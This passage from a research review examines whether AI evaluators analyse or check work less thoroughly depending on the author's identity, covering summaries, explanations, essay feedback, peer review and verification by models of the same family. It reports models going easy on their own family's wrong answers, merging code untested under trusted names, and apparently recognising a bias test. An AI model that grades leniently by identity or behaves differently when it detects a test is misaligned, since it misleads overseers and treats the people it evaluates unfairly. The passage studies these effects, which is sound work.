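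| **Different answers without reasoning** | 620 | 68 |

With reasoning, the share of pairs with different answers rose from 1.7 to 8.6 percent. Reasoning created 3,508 disagreements and resolved 620, and it created more than it resolved for every model and dataset.

The ratio of created to resolved disagreements makes reasoning look worse than it was, because nearly all the pairs agreed beforehand. Reasoning resolved 90 percent of existing disagreements and created disagreement in 8.6 percent of the pairs that had agreed. After reasoning, roughly one pair in ten disagreed, whether or not it had disagreed before. One would expect this if reasoning often replaced the first answer with a new and somewhat unpredictable one.

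A calculation by Pan and colleagues supports this reading. Let p be the chance that reasoning changes a "no" to a "yes", and q the chance that it changes a "yes" to a "no". If the two versions change independently, then

expected new disagreements = 2p(1 − p) × (pairs that began as two noes) + 2q(1 − q) × (pairs that began as two yeses)

For Qwen3-32B on the income question, p is about 0.077 and q about 0.104. With 3,720 pairs where both answers were no and 1,173 where both were yes, the formula predicts about 744 new disagreements and 18 resolved ones. The actual numbers were about 362 and 75. Independent changes would therefore also create more disagreements than they resolved, even without bias against either version.

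Pan and colleagues argue that chance can't explain the excess because they set the temperature to zero. But even at that setting, an irrelevant change in wording can change the course of a long piece of reasoning. Testing a placebo cue, such as a different hobby, would show how many pairs diverge for that reason alone.

The direction of the disagreements is more informative. Across all models and questions, the answer was "yes" only for the male or White version in 1,638 of the new disagreements and only for the female or non-White version in 1,870, a fairly even split like the one random changes would produce. But QwQ-32B predicted reoffending only for the non-White version in 269 pairs and only for the White version in 82, which is far too uneven to be chance. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-32B leaned the same way, 116 to 63, while Qwen3-32B was almost even.

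The conflicting answers also had high probabilities. Pan and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each tenth and measured the probability of a "yes" for both versions. In the pairs where reasoning led to different answers, these probabilities differed by an average of 2 percentage points without reasoning and 84 points at the end. Usually only one version's answer changed.

### Length and bias on test questions

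*Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (Luo, Maab and colleagues, 2025) examined whether longer reasoning goes with biased answers. Many of its questions describe two people and ask which one did something, without giving enough information to tell, so the correct answer is "unknown". In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, wrong answers tended to follow longer reasoning, but the correlation between length and correctness was only −0.15 to −0.23, so length accounts for at most about 5 percent of the variation in correctness. The main results give reasoning length by type of bias, such as age or religion, and by whether the answer was right, but not by the identity of the person in the question.

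On the questions with too little information, turning reasoning off lowered the model's accuracy from 78.9 to 63.6 percent and raised its bias score from 7.9 to 9.2. The score is the difference between the percentages of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers. A model trained to reason may work badly without reasoning, so this comparison doesn't prove that reasoning itself removes bias.

Having the model check its reasoning for specific faults was more useful. People who read 300 wrong answers found that the reasoning repeated a stereotype in 85 percent of them and used invented or irrelevant information in 74 percent. When Luo and colleagues had the model check its reasoning for these two faults, its bias score fell to 4.0 and its accuracy rose to 87.0 percent. Three other methods that used extra responses reduced the bias score only to between 6.0 and 7.0, so how the model used the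 extra reasoning seems to have mattered.

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, found large improvements in some model families. They gave models a list of words and asked them to attach one of two labels to each, such as "Ben" or "Julia". For careers and families, the score is

bias score = share of career words given "Ben" + share of family words given "Julia" − 1

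A model that always follows the stereotype scores 1, and one that divides each set of words evenly scores 0. Across fifteen stereotypes, reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average from 0.589 to 0.181. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.413 without reasoning and o3 averaged 0.130 with it, but the two models differ in more than reasoning. The averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B barely changed. The main results don't include any token counts, either overall or by identity.

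Reasoning had no clear effect on associations unrelated to social groups, such as linking "restore" with pleasant words. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may bring out values that developers taught the models, which would affect stereotypes but not ordinary word associations. The models may also have recognised the bias test, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes did in the word-sorting experiment. In that case, the improvement might not carry over to real job applications.

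There is a little evidence from applications. Vohra and Ravikiran repeated part of their name-swap audit with reasoning turned on, using two models in one field, and the slight ratings advantage for Black names moved closer to zero. They describe this rerun as exploratory.

In all these comparisons, reasoning is either on or off for both identities, so they can't show what happens when a model reasons for 1,500 tokens about one author's report and 1,000 about another's. But because the results are mixed, an auditor shouldn't assume that the author whose report got more reasoning also got the fairer decision.

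### Different content at the same length

Some reasoning is about the identity itself. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), models solved programming problems for users whose demographic details appeared in the prompt. The models referred to nationality more often in their reasoning than in their final responses, by 21.6 percentage points. Reasoning tokens about nationality would count as effort even if the model used none of them to work on the programming problem.

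An identity can also change which parts of the evidence a model emphasises. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared a model's reasoning about Black women and White men applying for the same job with the same résumés, and sorted the sentences into 16 groups. Differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5 percent of the identity's effect on the decision across eight résumés. This is a statistical association, and it was significant for only five of the résumés. Some of the sentences most strongly linked to rejection described the candidate as overqualified. A token count would show no gap if a model used 1,000 tokens on each candidate but called only one of them overqualified.

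## Do models write fuller accounts or check more carefully for some identities?

Changing an identity can change what a model writes about the same material, but the clearest differences are in wording and tone. In an experiment with public comments on proposed rules, models' summaries used slightly simpler language when the commenter was a street vendor instead of a financial analyst, but were almost exactly the same length. The evidence about checking comes from one small experiment, in which the name of a program's author affected how readily models accepted the code without testing it.

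### A street vendor and a financial analyst

American agencies must consider the substantive arguments in public comments on proposed rules, and some now use AI to sort and summarize the comments. An official who reads only a summary will miss any argument it leaves out. Kim and colleagues therefore tested whether models summarize a comment equally well regardless of who sends it.

The researchers gave each of 16 names two occupations, which made 32 identities. One version of a comment might begin "My name is Mary Miller, and I am a street vendor", and another would call her a financial analyst. They avoided occupations such as lawyer or professor, which suggest expertise in policy. The eight models, from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Flash, received a plain instruction to summarize the comment. Including repeats, alternative instructions and versions with added spelling errors, the models produced more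 than 106,000 summaries of the 182 comments. The main comparison of identities used 46,528 of these.

The most important measure was semantic similarity. Software converts the summary and the original comment into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and compares their directions:

similarity = (s · c) ÷ (|s| × |c|)

Here, s is the summary's embedding and c is the comment's. The result is close to 1 when the two texts are about the same things and close to 0 when they have little in common. Kim and colleagues also measured reading grade, tone and length.

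| Measure | Average | Street vendor minus financial analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the comment | 0.768 | −0.010 |
| Reading grade | 18.3 | −0.71 |
| Tone, from −1 to 1 | −0.25 | +0.03 |
| Length, as a share of the comment's length | 0.552 | −0.003 |

Similarity fell by about 1 percent. The drop appeared in all eight models, in comments to both agencies studied and under two other instructions, so it is probably not due to chance. The reading grade corresponds roughly to years of American schooling, so even the street vendor's summaries were at a postgraduate level.

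The evidence did not support an effect of gender on any of the four measures. Race had a statistically significant effect on tone and length, but a separate Bayesian analysis favoured no effect, and the estimates depended heavily on which names were used.

By contrast, the occupation estimates changed by 0 percent when Kim and colleagues analysed the names individually. They present this as a sign of robustness, but the average occupation gap could hardly have changed, because every name appeared equally often with both occupations. The gap could still differ from name to name, and an exploratory test suggested that the similarity gap did vary with race. The experiment also used only one occupation of each kind, so its result may be specific to street vendors and financial analysts.

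The evidence that street vendors got shorter summaries is weak. For a 300-word comment, the gap was about one word. It was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but the p-value is probably too low because the analysis assumed the occupation gap was the same for every comment. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a gap and no gap, favoured no gap by about six to one. The gap also disappeared under both of the other instructions.

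### What embedding similarity misses

Some of the similarity gap may come from the occupation label. One summary of a comment about power plants begins by describing the commenter as "an Evangelical Christian and street vendor". The comment doesn't mention street vending, so repeating the label moves the summary's embedding away from the comment's. "Financial analyst" may move it less, because finance is closer to regulation than street vending is. Kim and colleagues don't describe removing these labels before scoring.

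The label affects the reading grade too. The standard formula is

reading grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

"Financial analyst" has six syllables and "street vendor" has three. In a 100-word summary, mentioning the street vendor once instead of the financial analyst lowers the grade by about 0.35. Two mentions would account for the whole 0.71-grade gap. The effect is smaller in longer summaries, so repeating the job title probably explains only part of the gap.

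Repeated labels could also explain why the occupation gap seemed wider for badly written comments. Kim and colleagues suggest that low status and weak writing may compound each other, but they treat this as exploratory. Weak comments in their sample tended to be short. Of the 86 comments they classed as non-substantive, 78 were in the shorter half. A short comment usually gets a short summary, in which two words about the author's job make up a larger share of the text.

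Their most striking example is weaker evidence than it looks. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized one comment in detail when it was anonymous, but when it came from Mary Miller, a street vendor, the model reported that she had only introduced herself and had given no "further substantive feedback". The text below her introduction came from the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and the anonymous summary had described it as an announcement by the Environmental Protection Agency. The model may have treated the notice as someone else's text. The example also compares a street vendor with an anonymous commenter, so it doesn't show how the model would have summarized the same comment from a financial analyst.

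Similarity can also miss serious errors. If a comment opposes a repeal and the summary says it supports the repeal, the score may barely change because both texts are about the repeal. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures shared topics, not factual consistency. Evidence coverage would be more informative here because it would show whether the street vendor's summaries left out more of the arguments.

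### Explanations of a decision already made

Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked five models to explain decisions about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk. Each of the 80 scenarios had two versions that differed only in the person's apparent gender, race, age, religion or a combination of these. This task is somewhat closer to analysis than summarizing, which doesn't require the model to judge anything, but the prompt stated the decision, such as a rejection, and the model only had to justify it.

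Because the decision was fixed, a name couldn't lengthen an explanation by making a rejection more likely, but the model also never had to weigh the evidence to reach a verdict.

Veldanda's main finding was highly significant disparities on all eight measures, including length, tone and the number of distinct reasons. These tests used absolute differences, and ordinary variation between responses is enough to make those positive. The statistical test ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones, but absolute differences are never negative. The result would therefore have been just as significant if both explanations in every pair had been about the same person. This is also why four of the eight p-values are identical, at 2.7 × 10⁻⁶⁷. A recalculation gives that value for any 400 pairs of unequal scores, after the correction for eight tests.

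The signed differences are more useful:

| Comparison | Pairs | Words | Distinct reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 105 | +17.3* | +1.25* |
| Racial minorities minus White people | 145 | −2.2 | +0.44 |
| Older minus younger people | 75 | −2.6 | −0.31 |
| Muslims minus Christians | 40 | −14.2 | −1.55* |

An asterisk marks differences that were significant at the 5 percent level. The gap of 14.2 words between Muslims and Christians was not significant, but the gap in reasons was (p = 0.032). Veldanda made 25 signed comparisons, and four were significant, where chance alone would produce about one. The gap in reasons would not remain significant after correcting for 25 tests. The 40 religious pairs are also not independent, because they come from only eight scenarios, each given to five models.

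There was no significant racial gap in length, but the experiment could have missed a modest one. The published averages imply that the length difference within pairs had a standard deviation of about 72 words. If the spread was similar for race, the data are compatible with a gap anywhere from about 14 fewer words for minorities to 10 more. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* opens with an invented example in which a White man gets a careful explanation and a Black woman a curt one. The signed results offer little support for this pattern, since women got longer explanations than men.

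### Did Qwen run out of room?

Qwen3 32B accounts for about half of the variation in length. Its two explanations of the same decision differed in length by an average of 74 words, compared with 12.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. Sometimes it wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other.

A limit on response length could explain this. Veldanda allowed each response 512 tokens and deleted Qwen's reasoning before measuring the explanation, but doesn't state whether the reasoning counted towards the limit. If it did, 200 tokens of reasoning would leave room for about 230 words of explanation, and 500 tokens for about nine. The model would then have reasoned longer about the person who got the shorter explanation, so the apparent gap in effort would be reversed. GPT-OSS 120B also reasons before answering, so the limit may have affected it too.

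A few cut-off answers could change the averages. The 17.3 extra words for women add up to about 1,800 words across 105 pairs. Seven more cut-off answers for men than for women, each missing 250 words, would account for nearly all of them. An imbalance of only two or three would account for the 14.2-word gap between Muslims and Christians. Cut-off answers affect the significance tests less, because those tests count how often each group got more words and ignore how many more. Veldanda doesn't break down the signed results by model, so it's unclear whether the gaps depend on Qwen.

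Veldanda also told Qwen and GPT-OSS to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length. Qwen's difference rose from 74 to 101 words under the first instruction, though this could be chance. Veldanda suggests that models learn such disparities in training and that prompts can't easily remove them. Random variation and cut-off answers would produce the same result, because telling a model to be fair wouldn't prevent either.

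No human readers judged whether the longer explanations were better. Software estimated the number of reasons by grouping an explanation's sentences by the similarity of their embeddings and counting each group as one reason, so one complaint in two very different wordings may count twice. In the comparison of women and men, each extra "reason" came with about 14 extra words, roughly the length of a sentence, so the measure may add little to a count of sentences.

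### Feedback on student essays

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) examines the feedback that four older models, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, gave on 600 essays by American eighth-graders. The essays either discussed compulsory community service or argued that a "face" photographed on Mars was a natural landform. The models read each essay first with no information about its author, and then again with a sentence such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student has a learning disability designation".

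To find how the feedback differed, Tan and colleagues compared the odds of each word appearing:

log-odds ratio = log[f₁ ÷ (1 − f₁)] − log[f₂ ÷ (1 − f₂)]

Here f₁ and f₂ are the word's shares of all words in the two sets of feedback. The full version also stabilizes the estimates for rare words. Compared with feedback for White students, feedback for Black students used words such as "great", "excellent" and "powerful" relatively more often, and words such as "evidence", "claim", "specific" and "unclear" less often. Feedback for Hispanic students used "English", "vocabulary" and "verb" more often, and "reasoning" and "counterargument" less often. When the model was told of a learning disability, it used more praise and simpler language, and suggested shorter sentences.

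Tan and colleagues conclude that stereotyped praise and attention to language displaced comments on ideas and evidence. If so, some students got less analysis of their arguments. But the method compares shares of words, which can fall even when the number of comments stays the same. Suppose one student's feedback mentions evidence or reasoning ten times in 400 words, and another's contains the same ten mentions plus 100 words of praise. The share falls from 2.5 to 2 percent, although both students received the same criticism. Counting the comments on each part of the argument would distinguish added praise from a real loss of analysis.

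To measure the shift, they listed the 20 most distinctive words for each label and calculated what share of the feedback those words made up. The words for the Black label rose from 1.0 percent of the feedback without a label to 2.9 percent with it. Labelling the student White also raised the share of these same words, to 1.4 percent, so part of the increase came from mentioning race at all. The words for the learning disability label doubled from 3.3 to 6.6 percent when that label was added.

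These increases are probably somewhat too large, because Tan and colleagues measured the words in the same feedback they had used to choose them. The word lists for race and gender were also fairly unstable. The two essay topics shared only 24 to 38 percent of the top words for race and gender, compared with 63 to 72 percent for learning needs and motivation. When Tan and colleagues ran a further test with new feedback, replacing the labels with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, the shifts were smaller and less consistent.

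The instructions may have encouraged the models to use the labels, because they called for feedback that would "best address the student's needs". For a student with a learning disability, that could reasonably mean simpler language. Race is a much weaker reason to change the feedback, because it doesn't indicate what help a student needs with an essay.

*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) instead changed gendered words inside the essays, such as "he" to "she". This shifted the embeddings of the feedback by small to medium amounts. Feedback on the female versions was often more directive, while feedback on the male versions encouraged students to develop their own ideas. Tan and colleagues found something closer to the reverse, since girls saw more of the tentative words "consider" and "may". Comparing embeddings also has the same weakness here as in the public-comment experiment,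 because quoting "she" rather than "he" changes the embedding even when the advice is identical.

### Comments in peer reviews

Peer review requires closer analysis than summarizing, so a difference in depth should be easier to see there. Howell and colleagues counted the comments in GPT-4o mini's reviews and found that race and gender changed the count by at most 0.03 in a review with ten comments, as small an effect as they had on the scores. Work from less prestigious universities received slightly more comments, but the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level, even with more than 80,000 reviews.

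The model reported its number of comments correctly in all but three reviews. But equal counts don't establish equal depth, because a request for one more citation counts as much as the discovery of a fatal error. The ten papers had also passed peer review at *PNAS*, which probably left few serious errors to find.

### Merge or test

Only one of these experiments let the model choose whether to check the work. In September 2026, an individual researcher showed short Python programs to three open models: Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. A line of text named the AI system that had supposedly written each program. The model could merge the code (accept it into the project) or test it first. In the main version, testing took three minutes, and merging a program with a bug led to two hours of lost time.

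At those costs, merging makes sense only if the chance of a bug is below 3/120, or 2.5 percent. Each of the 63 programs came in a working version and a version with a planted bug, so a reviewer had good reason to test nearly everything. The researcher used the probabilities that the model gave to its two possible answers:

probability of merging = P(merge) ÷ [P(merge) + P(test)]

Reading these probabilities directly avoids the random variation that comes from sampling one answer at a time.

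With English instructions, Qwen was most willing to merge code labeled as a Claude model's and least willing to merge code labeled as its own family's. gpt-oss chose to test more often whenever the code had a named author. Its probability of merging fell least for OpenAI's models, while Gemma names changed 34 of its 126 decisions from merging to testing. But the label that reduced merging most, by 20 percentage points, was "an external assistant", which has no reputation. The three reviewers did not rank the authors the same way, although each was fairly consistent in its own ranking.

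Translating the instructions into Polish or Chinese reversed Qwen's reaction to a meaningless label, even though the code and author's name stayed the same. The table shows changes in Qwen's probability of merging compared with no label.

| Author label | English | Polish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless name | +0.077 | −0.021 | −0.031 |
| AI models that Qwen recognized | +0.100 | −0.010 | +0.015 |
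| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.189 | +0.031 | +0.080 |

In English, much of the apparent trust in known models came from the presence of any name, even a meaningless one. The preference for American over Chinese models was 2.7 points in English but reversed in Polish (−1.2) and Chinese (−3.9). Claude Opus 4.6 did better than a meaningless name in all three languages, by about 11, 5 and 11 points, so not every effect of reputation depended on the language.

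This is the most direct evidence that an author's identity can change a model's willingness to check identical work, but it is limited. The model answered with one word, with reasoning turned off, and never ran a test. The main results average the working and faulty programs together, so they don't show whether more bugs got through under a trusted name. The researcher checked only ten of the programs and left the other 53 to an AI agent, and the project took less than 17 hours.

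### Less analysis or different wording?

The outcomes use different units, but comparing each gap with a suitable baseline gives a rough idea of its size.

| Outcome | Size of the gap | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Length of summaries, by occupation | 0.6% shorter for the street vendor | No meaningful difference |
| Reading grade of summaries, by occupation | 0.71 grades lower for the street vendor | Different style, partly from the label itself |
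| Similarity of summaries, by occupation | About 1% lower for the street vendor | Unclear without a check of which arguments are missing |
| Length of explanations, by gender | 17 words longer for women | Unclear, and possibly an effect of the token limit |
| Reasons in explanations, by religion | 1.55 fewer for Muslims | Possibly less analysis, on weak evidence |
| Distinctive words in essay feedback, by race | From 1.0% to 2.9% of words for Black students | Different tone, and perhaps fewer comments on the argument |
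| Comments in peer reviews, by race or gender | At most 0.3% | No difference in number, with depth unknown |
| Qwen's probability of merging code, in English | From about 20% under a meaningless name to 31% under Claude Opus 4.6 | Less willingness to check |

Telling a model that a student was Black nearly tripled the share of the feedback made up of that label's distinctive words, the largest relative change in the table. The tasks and measures differ too much for this to show that race matters more than the other labels. Names alone had weaker or less consistent effects in the public comments, the essay feedback and the peer reviews.

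A student who received fewer comments about evidence would be worse off even if the model had examined every essay equally closely. A model may detect a weak argument and still omit it from feedback meant to be encouraging. The feedback therefore shows how much analysis the student receives, which can be less than the model has done.

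## What do effort gaps mean for using models as evaluators?

An effort gap does harm when the lighter examination misses something a closer one would have found, or leaves the author with less useful feedback. A lighter examination helps the author if the evaluator is looking for faults, but hurts the author if the evaluator is looking for merit.

### Missed flaws and missed merits

Suppose a model reviews 1,000 submissions from each of two groups, and 200 in each group have a serious flaw. The model examines group A's work more closely and detects 80 percent of its flawed submissions, compared with 70 percent of group B's. It therefore misses 40 flawed submissions from group A and 60 from group B.

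If the model accepts everything else, group B gets 860 acceptances and group A gets 840. Group B benefits at first, but 7.0 percent of its accepted work is flawed, compared with 4.8 percent of group A's. People who rely on the accepted work are worse off. If the flaws are discovered later, group B will also look more careless, although both groups made the same number of mistakes.

Now suppose the model screens job applications and shortlists only those in which it finds an outstanding strength. If 20 percent of applicants in each group have one and the detection rates are the same as before, the model shortlists 160 people from group A and 140 from group B. This time, the 20 extra people it misses in group B are strong candidates who lose their chance at the job.

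Closer checking can also produce more false alarms. Suppose groups A and B each have 800 sound submissions. If the model wrongly rejects 5 percent of group A's and 3 percent of group B's, group A loses 40 and group B loses 24.

Graders look for both faults and merits, so a model that reads one group's work less carefully tends to give that group marks closer to the middle. Even a student who gets the right mark may get less detailed feedback.

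These rates are illustrative. Only measurement on each task can show whether a model that spends more effort on a group's work catches more of its flaws.

### From effort to errors

Detection rates are easy to overstate. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) had models review answers, some of which relied on a clause that a newer version of the document had replaced. When any complaint about a faulty answer counted as a catch, Gemma caught 76 percent and Qwen 2.5 14B caught 62 percent. When the complaint had to name the replaced clause and object that it was no longer in force, Gemma's rate fell to 24 percent and Qwen's to 33 percent, which reversed their ranking. Almost every complaint named the right clause, but many gave the wrong reason. The models also complained about a large share of the correct answers.

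An identity that only makes a model more critical could therefore look like one that makes it more careful. To tell them apart, an auditor should count a flaw as caught only when the model gives the right reason, and should report those catches alongside false alarms on the sound versions. Judging reasons is difficult, though. In a check of 50 replies, a person agreed with the study's scoring code on 35 (70 percent), short of the 95 percent the plan required.

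*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) uses a design well suited to this question. It tests models on manuscripts with planted errors and varies the prestige of the authors' institutions. Some errors contradict only a figure, so a model that reads the text alone can't find them. Comparing how often models catch these errors at each level of prestige would show whether prestige affects which parts of a paper a model examines. However, the low-prestige institutions are fictitious, so a difference could come from their unfamiliarity.

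### Models that check their own family's work

Companies and researchers increasingly use one model to check another's output, where the relevant identity is a model family, such as Claude or Gemini. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models checking solutions tended to accept wrong ones from themselves or their own family. They also accepted more wrong answers from other families' models when those models' solutions resembled their own. Shared mistakes would explain this better than bias toward a name, because two models that make the same error would overlook it in each other's work however that work was labeled.

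In *Identity-cued scoring asymmetry in LLM verification of realist CMO extraction*, Søfteland, Kvernebo and Bhatti-Søfteland (2026) asked whether a same-family advantage is large enough to matter. They used material from a realist synthesis, a type of evidence review that examines why a programme works in some settings but not in others. The findings of such a review link a context, a mechanism and an outcome. For example, in small clinics (context), reminders from a nurse the patients know may build trust (mechanism), so more of them attend (outcome).

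Five models extracted findings from 74 evidence items. One model from each of the same five families then scored all the extractions, including its own family's, from 0 to 3 for overall integrity. This gave 1,850 combinations of item, extractor and verifier, and 11,747 usable assessments.

Before any adjustment, four of the five families had a statistically clear advantage when their own verifier scored them. But some verifiers were stricter than others with every family, by up to 0.43 points. Suppose a lenient verifier gives all five models' work 2.6, and the other four verifiers give all of it 2.3. The lenient verifier's own family gets 0.3 points more from it than from the others, without any favouritism. Søfteland and colleagues adjusted for these differences in strictness.

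They then compared the remaining advantage with how much each verifier's scores drifted when it scored the same extractions again. For Gemini, Grok and Qwen, the advantage was smaller than this drift, even after allowing for sampling error. Claude and Codex were borderline. When the researchers resampled whole evidence items, the 95 percent interval for the advantage minus the drift ran from −0.265 to +0.043 for Claude and from −0.183 to +0.010 for Codex. Both intervals are mostly below zero, but they don't rule out an advantage slightly larger than the drift.

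The result also depended on the content. For findings that programmes did not work, the researchers measured a separate noise floor from 25 repeated cases per extractor. On these findings, only Qwen's same-family difference was clearly larger than the drift, although it had been well within the drift in the main analysis. A single noise floor for the whole task would have hidden this.

Søfteland and colleagues did not plant any fabricated findings, so their scores can't show whether a verifier misses more of its own family's errors. Each family's label also appeared only on text that family had written. A true identity swap, such as putting the Claude label on Grok's extraction, would separate a reaction to the name from a reaction to the writing. The study covers one evidence review, uses one model per family, and measures scores instead of effort.

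### When is a gap large enough to matter?

Someone who has to trust a single score can sensibly start by comparing an advantage with how much the score drifts when they ask the model again. If asking again changes the score more than changing the name does, the unreliable score is the more urgent problem.

Over many decisions, however, a consistent advantage remains after random drift cancels out. Suppose repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and a favoured name adds 0.1 points, a fifth of that. A submission whose average score is exactly at the pass mark passes 50 percent of the time under the ordinary name and 58 percent under the favoured one. Among 1,000 such submissions, the favoured name would produce about 79 extra passes.

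A gap below the noise floor can be negligible for one essay and serious for a national exam. Counting the extra wrong decisions and weighing the harm each one causes is more useful than looking at the size of the gap alone. Twenty more undetected flaws per 1,000 submissions might be tolerable in a first screening that people will check, but not in the final review of drug-safety reports. A 5 percent gap in reasoning tokens mainly affects the cost of running the model if it doesn't change the flaws caught, the false alarms or the feedback.

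### Hiding the author's name

Removing the name is the most obvious remedy, and in one experiment it would have made a noticeable difference. When Howell and colleagues revealed to GPT-4o mini who had written otherwise identical papers, the share of reviews recommending rejection fell by slightly less than two percentage points, or about a quarter of its average of around 7 percent. That drop was several times the gap between more and less prestigious universities. Blinding would thus have treated authors more equally, but it would not necessarily have improved the decisions. All ten papers had already appeared in *PNAS*, so many of the extra rejections under blinding were probably mistakes.

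Blinding fails when the content or style reveals the author, as the original titles and abstracts of some of those papers did. More thorough blinding removes more evidence. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* left out acknowledgements and reference lists as well as names, and a reviewer without the references can't check whether the cited work supports a claim. Blinding also hides credentials, which may be relevant to claims a reviewer can't verify.

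Revealing the author's name after the review keeps some of that information. The model writes a full review and gives a provisional score without knowing who the author is. It then receives the author's credentials in a second request and decides only whether any claim needs further support. For the bus-lane report, the model would recalculate the average before learning whether a professor or a student wrote the report, and use the credentials only to decide whether to ask for the original timing records.

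The case for this remedy depends on an untested prediction by Bartoš and colleagues about names revealed after reading. The name could still affect the final score, so the first review should be kept for comparison. The extra request also adds cost.

### Checklists and equal budgets

Telling a model to treat everyone equally is easy, but it did not significantly reduce the differences in length that Veldanda measured. A fixed checklist is more demanding because it makes the model answer the same questions about every submission.

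The most thorough version uses a separate request for each question. In *Rubricon* (2026), a system that writes and refines grading criteria, the checking model receives only one criterion and the response it is grading, without the original task. Its judgements agreed closely with those of experts who graded the same responses against the same criteria. There is little need to include the author's name in such a request, so a checklist combines well with blinding. However, *Rubricon* collects three judgements per criterion, so a ten-item checklist takes 30 requests per submission.

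A checklist only covers flaws that someone thought to list. A ticked box also doesn't prove that the model did the check, since the reviewers in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* usually pointed to the right clause even when their reason was wrong. Asking for the result of the check is safer. Software can verify the answer to "What is the average of the five figures in the table?", whereas a model can easily say yes to "Are the calculations correct?" without checking them.

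Equal reasoning budgets are easier to impose but do less to make scrutiny equal. A model may not use its whole budget, and two 1,500-token reviews can examine completely different things. An operator can also meet the requirement by giving everyone's work a superficial reading.

Giving every submission the same number of repeated reviews is more reliable, but it removes only the random part of the error. If a score has a consistent bias b and a run-to-run standard deviation s, then averaging K independent runs gives

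expected squared error = b² + s²/K

If an evaluator's scores have a bias of 0.3 points and a standard deviation of 0.6, the expected squared error is 0.45 for one run and about 0.11 for the average of sixteen. More runs cannot reduce it below 0.09, because averaging leaves the bias unchanged. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), using sixteen evaluations instead of one raised a checking model's accuracy only from 74.7 to 77.5 percent, partly because the model kept making the same errors on harder examples.

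### Several evaluators and human checks

Using different models instead of running one model several times can reduce bias as well as noise, if the models have different weaknesses. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that strong reasoning models gained the most when a model from another family checked their solutions.

The effect of an effort gap also depends on how the evaluators' findings are combined. Suppose three models each detect 80 percent of the flaws in group A's work and 70 percent of those in group B's, wrongly flag 5 percent of sound work, and make their mistakes independently.

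| Rule for rejecting a submission | Flaws caught, group A | Flaws caught, group B | Sound work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, working alone | 80% | 70% | 5% |
| At least two of three models object | 89.6% | 78.4% | 0.7% |
| Any of three models objects | 99.2% | 97.3% | 14.3% |

Majority voting among three models catches more flaws in both groups but widens the gap between them from 10 to 11.2 points. Rejecting any submission that at least one model objects to nearly closes the gap, but it also rejects one sound submission in seven. These figures assume that the models err independently. Real models make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. If all three skim the work of unknown authors, adding a fourth that does the same won't help.

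Another option is to let the models decide only when enough of them agree. *Beyond human gold standards* (2025) tested this with small open models on 1,020 abstracts of rheumatology clinical trials, and withheld a decision whenever too few models gave the same response. People then have to settle the withheld cases. An operator should count these cases for each group, because a group will wait longer for its results if the models disagree more often about its work.

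Researchers can also use human ratings to correct a model's scores. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) estimates the human preference behind each response and uses measured features of the case to model how far a language model departs from it. The corrected scores agreed better with human ratings on two benchmarks and six models. In principle, the identity of a submission's author could be one of those features. But adding half a point to every submission from group B would raise the scores of flawed and sound work alike, and it would not find the errors the model missed. Human raters may also have an effort gap, as the landlords and employers did.

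Human checks are more useful when they include work that the model has accepted, since that is where the missed flaws are. But random checks alone are an inefficient way to find a gap. In the example with 40 and 60 missed flaws, people would have to examine about 1,760 accepted submissions per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, which is more than either group has. With planted flaws, about 290 flawed submissions per group would be enough. An organization with limited staff could use planted flaws to measure the gap and save its reviewers for the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

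### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. The European Commission gives the example of a system that evaluates job candidates. A journal's reviewing tool does not obviously belong in any of these categories.

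The duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, as AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

Providers will then need practices to detect, prevent and correct certain biases. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, describes these as biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Because the law covers biases based on their likely effects, it could apply to a screening tool that analyzes applications under some names less thoroughly, even before anyone shows that the tool rejected the wrong people. But the law does not require equal scrutiny in itself, and a gap with no likely effect on anyone's rights seems to fall outside it.

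This duty is also part of the Act's rules on training and testing data, so it is poorly suited to a gap that appears only when the finished model runs. *It's complicated* (2025), a legal and technical analysis of the Act, finds that the Act's requirements for input data and output monitoring are often inconsistent, and recommends more specific auditing methods.

American credit rules address unequal scrutiny more directly. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.4 General rules* ban discrimination, conscious or not, in "any aspect of a credit transaction". The definition of a credit transaction in the eCFR, the online collection of federal regulations, expressly includes "investigation procedures". One of the bureau's examples of illegal treatment is a lender that asks a minority applicant for more documents than a similar non-minority applicant. The example does not depend on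 the lender refusing the loan.

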